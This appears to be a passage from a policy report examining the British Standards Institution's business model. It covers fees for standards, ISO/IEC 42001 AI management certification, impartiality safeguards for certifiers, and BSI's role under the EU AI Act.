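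The main argument for charging for standards is that volunteers do not do all the work, and BSI has to pay staff to run committees, consult the public, edit drafts and take part in international work. If it stopped charging readers, someone else would have to pay. Sales also spread the cost among the people who use standards, including firms that never sent anyone to a committee.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on part of this dispute in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit groups had asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a product that follows one can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests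 of the standards bodies, and a lower court upheld the refusal.

The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in releasing these standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. But the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright, or order standards bodies to give them away. The case was about access to documents held by an EU institution.

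ISO and IEC later brought their own case in the EU's General Court, challenging the Commission's release of harmonised standards based on their texts. They have a lot to lose because many European standards reproduce international ones, and readers who can get such a text from the Commission have less reason to buy it from a national body.

UK courts do not have to follow the 2024 ruling, though they may take it into account. Its reasoning would apply fairly well to the UK's designated standards, since these have a similar legal effect. Even without a UK ruling, BSI could lose sales, because it publishes European standards as British Standards and some customers may use a free copy from the EU instead.

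The UK government has so far defended charging for standards, most directly in the business department's reply to an MP. BSI expects the argument to continue. It mentions in its list of principal risks that it is currently discussing how to make standards more accessible with governments and other standards bodies.

Free access to all of BSI's standards would be expensive. Knowledge Solutions earned £78.1m from customers in 2025, more than ten times what BSI received in grants. The government would not need to replace all of that, because some of it comes from advice and commissioned work, and companies might still pay for good search tools and alerts. Making only the standards with a legal role free would cost less, but BSI does not publish their share of sales, so the difference is hard to estimate.

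Another option is to charge the organisations that take part. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) relies heavily on its members' contributions and lets anyone download its standards for free. But fees can keep out small firms and consumer groups, whose views committees are supposed to hear.

BSI has made some exceptions to its charges. BS 30417, on protective equipment that fits people of different sizes and needs, is free, and people downloaded it more than 1,800 times in the months after BSI published it in September 2025. Very small firms can also use the whole catalogue at a low price. In a survey of those users, 75% said their productivity had improved, which is encouraging, but the survey didn't include firms that still found the price too high.

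## How does this structure shape BSI's AI standards and AI certification?

Much of BSI's AI work centres on ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for the system by which an organisation manages its development or use of AI. BSI represents the UK in the international work on the standard, sells the text, trains people to use it and certifies organisations that follow it.

### From committee to certificate

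A company that makes software for sorting job applications might seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because its customers want evidence that it manages AI responsibly.

| Step | Who does it | Which side of BSI |
|---|---|---|
| UK experts comment on drafts and agree a national position | Volunteers on BSI's AI committee, ART/1 | National role |
| Experts from many countries settle the text | A joint committee of ISO and IEC | National role, as one member among many |
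| The British edition goes on sale | BSI | National role |
| The company's staff take a course on the standard | BSI or a rival | Commercial |
| The company finds out how ready it is for an audit | BSI's pre-certification service or a rival's | Commercial |
| Auditors visit, and the company gets its certificate | BSI or a rival | Commercial |
| Assessors check that the certifier is competent and impartial | UKAS, or an accreditation body abroad | Outside BSI |

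Once the standard is published, the company can avoid BSI altogether by buying the text from ISO and everything else from another certifier. LRQA, for example, also sells training, a "gap analysis" of what a client still has to do, and certification.

Some of the volunteers come from organisations with their own interest in AI audits. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), the members of ART/1 include Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy. ICAEW is the professional body for chartered accountants, and accountancy firms are beginning to sell AI audits too.

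### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors would check whether the recruitment-software company has policies for developing AI, has put people in charge of the risks, and finds and corrects problems. They do not certify that a particular version of the software is safe or treats all applicants fairly. A company with a good management system can still release a biased model, although it should be more likely to notice the bias.

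BSI's publicity can suggest that certification shows more than it does. When BSI (2025) announced its UKAS accreditation, it told organisations that certification would demonstrate that their AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently, and ethically". An audit of a company's management can support part of that claim, but it only samples the company's processes and cannot establish the claim for every AI system the company builds.

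BSI has a separate service for testing AI systems themselves. In 2025 it carried out its first assessments of AI performance and issued its first "Mark of Trust" for the results. The UKAS accreditation was for ISO/IEC 42001, so it may not cover this mark.

### How big is the AI business?

BSI's AI work is mainly in Regulatory Services, where BSI says growing demand for AI assessment helped to offset a slowdown in medical device approvals. BSI does not publish its AI revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the offset came from AI.

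The other evidence suggests that BSI's AI certification business is small. BSI says its ISO/IEC 42001 work "scaled significantly" in 2025, but reports only "several certificates issued", with many more in the pipeline. By comparison, more than 20,000 of its clients have ISO 9001 certificates. Its AI and digital trust schemes, which include information security and privacy, together took up just over 500 audit days. That is enough work for two or three auditors if each spends 200 days a year on audits.

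BSI's evidence that demand will grow comes largely from its own surveys. In July 2025, BSI (2025) reported that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The polling company Focaldata had surveyed 8,911 working professionals in eight countries that February. In its annual report, BSI gives the figure as 54% of "business leaders", without explaining the difference.

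BSI sells this kind of validation, so it has a reason to ask the question and publicise the answer. Respondents can say that a check would increase trust without paying for a certificate every year. BSI also reports that 26% of business leaders say their organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Those steps could range from reading the standard to booking an audit.

### The "wild west" warning

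In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the shop page for the British edition, describes requirements meant to show that auditors are competent, consistent and reliable. Competence is difficult to achieve because, as ICAEW points out, one person rarely has all the technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills the work needs.

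BSI announced the British edition on 21 July and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said hundreds of UK firms offered AI assurance, and that many of these services came from AI developers themselves, which raised doubts about independence. On 17 November it announced that it was the first certifier in the world with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and repeated the warning.

The timing looks awkward because BSI published rules for telling good auditors from bad ones less than four months before its certification arm became the first to complete UKAS's process. BSI also mixed its two roles in the July announcement. It was introducing a standard as the national standards body, but it also mentioned that it had certified KPMG Australia and described the biggest accountancy firms as "following in BSI's footsteps". This is advertising for the certification business, and it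 fits poorly with BSI's undertaking to try to avoid confusion between its roles.

But BSI had limited power to shape the rules in its own favour. UK experts contributed to ISO/IEC 42006, but it is an international standard, and ISO (2025) sells it directly for 159 Swiss francs. Although the memorandum's ban on discriminating between certifiers is weaker for international standards, general rules on auditors' competence seem unlikely to help BSI more than LRQA or Intertek.

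UKAS also dealt with certifiers other than BSI. In autumn 2025 it listed seven certifiers in its first group, including BSI, LRQA, Intertek and ISOQAR, and said that 12 more were pursuing applications. Its assessors were watching audits in the UK, the US, China and India. LRQA and ISOQAR have since gained accreditation as well.

The Swiss company SGS served the UK market as an accredited certifier before BSI did. It had certified Brookcourt Solutions, a British cybersecurity firm, by June 2025, according to SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK’s First ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management* (2025). Its accreditation came from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the US. BSI (2026) announced its own ANAB accreditation on 10 March 2026. It already had one from the Dutch body, Raad voor Accreditatie, so it became the first certifier to hold all three.

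Stricter rules probably help large certifiers. A small firm of AI specialists may understand the technology better than BSI's auditors but be unable to afford accreditation. BSI shares this advantage with its big rivals, so the advantage doesn't depend on BSI being the national standards body.

ISO/IEC 42006 will also do less about the "wild west" than BSI's warning suggests, because it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. It does not cover testing chatbots for dangerous answers, for example. Mallowah cautioned that people sometimes wrongly assume it covers every kind of AI audit.

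### How BSI is supposed to stay impartial

Accredited certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from consulting on the management systems they certify. They can still give general training. Normec, another certifier, says in its *Principles of impartiality and objectivity* that it does not advise certified clients or carry out their internal audits, but that it may provide information to help clients prepare if the help is not tailored to one client.

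BSI's courses on ISO/IEC 42001 can fit within this rule fairly easily. Its pre-certification service comes closer to breaking it. BSI could tell the recruitment-software company that it lacks a procedure for checking its training data. If BSI then wrote the procedure, its auditors would later be judging their colleagues' work. BSI does not explain in its annual report exactly where the service stops.

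The 2025 sale of Digital Trust Consulting removed one possible conflict of interest, because BSI no longer owns a cybersecurity consultancy whose clients might also want BSI certificates. BSI did not give this as a reason for the sale.

BSI's *Certification Business Policy* says that BSI also has "independent impartiality committees around the world", whose main job is to safeguard its impartiality. The policy does not name their members or explain what they can do if managers ignore them. NSI (2026), another UK certifier, gives more detail about its own committee. That committee includes outside stakeholders, no single interest can dominate it, and it can take its concerns to the board.

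Outsiders can see little of how BSI treats its clients. Its public directory shows whether a certificate is current, suspended or was withdrawn in the last month. BSI suspends clients only in exceptional circumstances, and it does not publish complaints against itself or its clients unless a court requires it to. A client that disagrees with a decision has 21 days to appeal, and BSI staff who were not involved in the dispute consider the appeal.

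BSI says it does not link the pay of its notified body staff to the number of assessments they carry out or to a manufacturer's success. Its notified body work so far covers medical devices, not AI. This pay policy is a useful safeguard at the level of individual assessors, but senior executives still earn larger bonuses when group profit and revenue rise.

The strongest safeguard is probably the threat of losing accreditation. UKAS says it accredited BSI after a detailed assessment of its technical capability and management system. If BSI issued AI certificates carelessly, the scandal could also hurt its much larger business in ISO 9001 and information security. This gives BSI good reason to be strict, although UKAS sees only a sample of audits and charges the certifiers it assesses.

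### The client still pays

The recruitment-software company chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another next time. A certifier that finds serious problems may therefore lose a customer.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Their experiment, published in 2013, covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

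Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the limit, and the factories facing the new audits cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that how auditors are paid and checked can change what they report, but it does not show that BSI's auditors are lenient. BSI has more to lose from a scandal than a small local auditor. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from ending clients' control over hiring and payment.

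AI certification may be harder to police in one respect, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company's process for reviewing AI risks is good enough. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the numbers. UKAS can watch an audit, but this is a weaker test than an unexpected repeat because the auditor knows that UKAS is watching.

### BSI and the EU AI Act

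The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, could create a larger market for BSI than voluntary certificates have. The law puts heavy duties on providers of high-risk AI, such as hiring software. Article 17 requires them to have a quality management system.

The matching harmonised standard is EN 18286, the first for the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Tristan Marcelin's European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reported that the other harmonised standards were still in development.

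BSI takes part in this work through CEN and CENELEC, and it says it played a "leading role" in aligning standards with regulation, including the quality management standard, EN 18286. But it did not run the committee that wrote EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), lists Danish Standards, BSI's counterpart in Denmark, as the secretariat.

BSI also wants to assess AI systems as a notified body under the Act. In November 2025 it said it was being evaluated for this role, and in its annual report it described "early pipelines" of future assessments. It is unclear whether an EU country had designated it by December 2026.

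Only some high-risk AI systems need these assessments. Providers of hiring software can assess themselves under the Act, so the company in the example would not need a notified body. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards that cover the requirements, but without such standards they must use a notified body. By helping to finish the standards, BSI could therefore reduce demand for assessments it hopes to sell.

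Medical devices that contain AI are a more promising market for BSI, which is already a leading notified body for them. The 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keep AI assessment within the existing procedures for many regulated products. Where the relevant product law provides for it, they also let existing notified bodies submit a single application and undergo one combined assessment. BSI can support its application with documents from its earlier designations.

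The same amendments delay the income, because the duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. BSI has more time to train assessors and obtain its designation, but it must fund its preparations for longer, and some clients will probably put off buying help.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late standards as one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. BSI could not have met those deadlines alone, but if certifiers were steering the work to create business quickly, the standards would probably not have been late.

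EU law does not treat BSI's standards and certification roles as incompatible. The AI Act requires notified bodies to take part in European standards work, or at least keep up with it, but bars them from consultancy that would compromise their independence.

The standards process has still drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater openness would also make it easier to see what BSI and other certifiers argue for in committees.

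### Public money for AI work

BSI also does AI work that taxpayers help to fund. In October 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory launched the AI Standards Hub with government support. The hub helps people find AI standards and take part in writing them. The Turing, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads the project.

BridgeAI is a £100m programme from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, to help businesses adopt AI. BSI was still working on it in 2025, advising on standards and trustworthy use. BSI does not give its share of the £100m in its account of the work, but its government grants for everything, including standards, came to £7.5m in 2025. BSI and Innovate UK also run a Standards Challenge Fund, through which BSI is developing a standard on putting generative AI into use.

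This work could bring customers to BSI's certifiers. A small firm that learns about ISO/IEC 42001 from BSI through a public programme may well ask BSI for a quote when it wants a certificate. The ring fence does not prevent this advantage.
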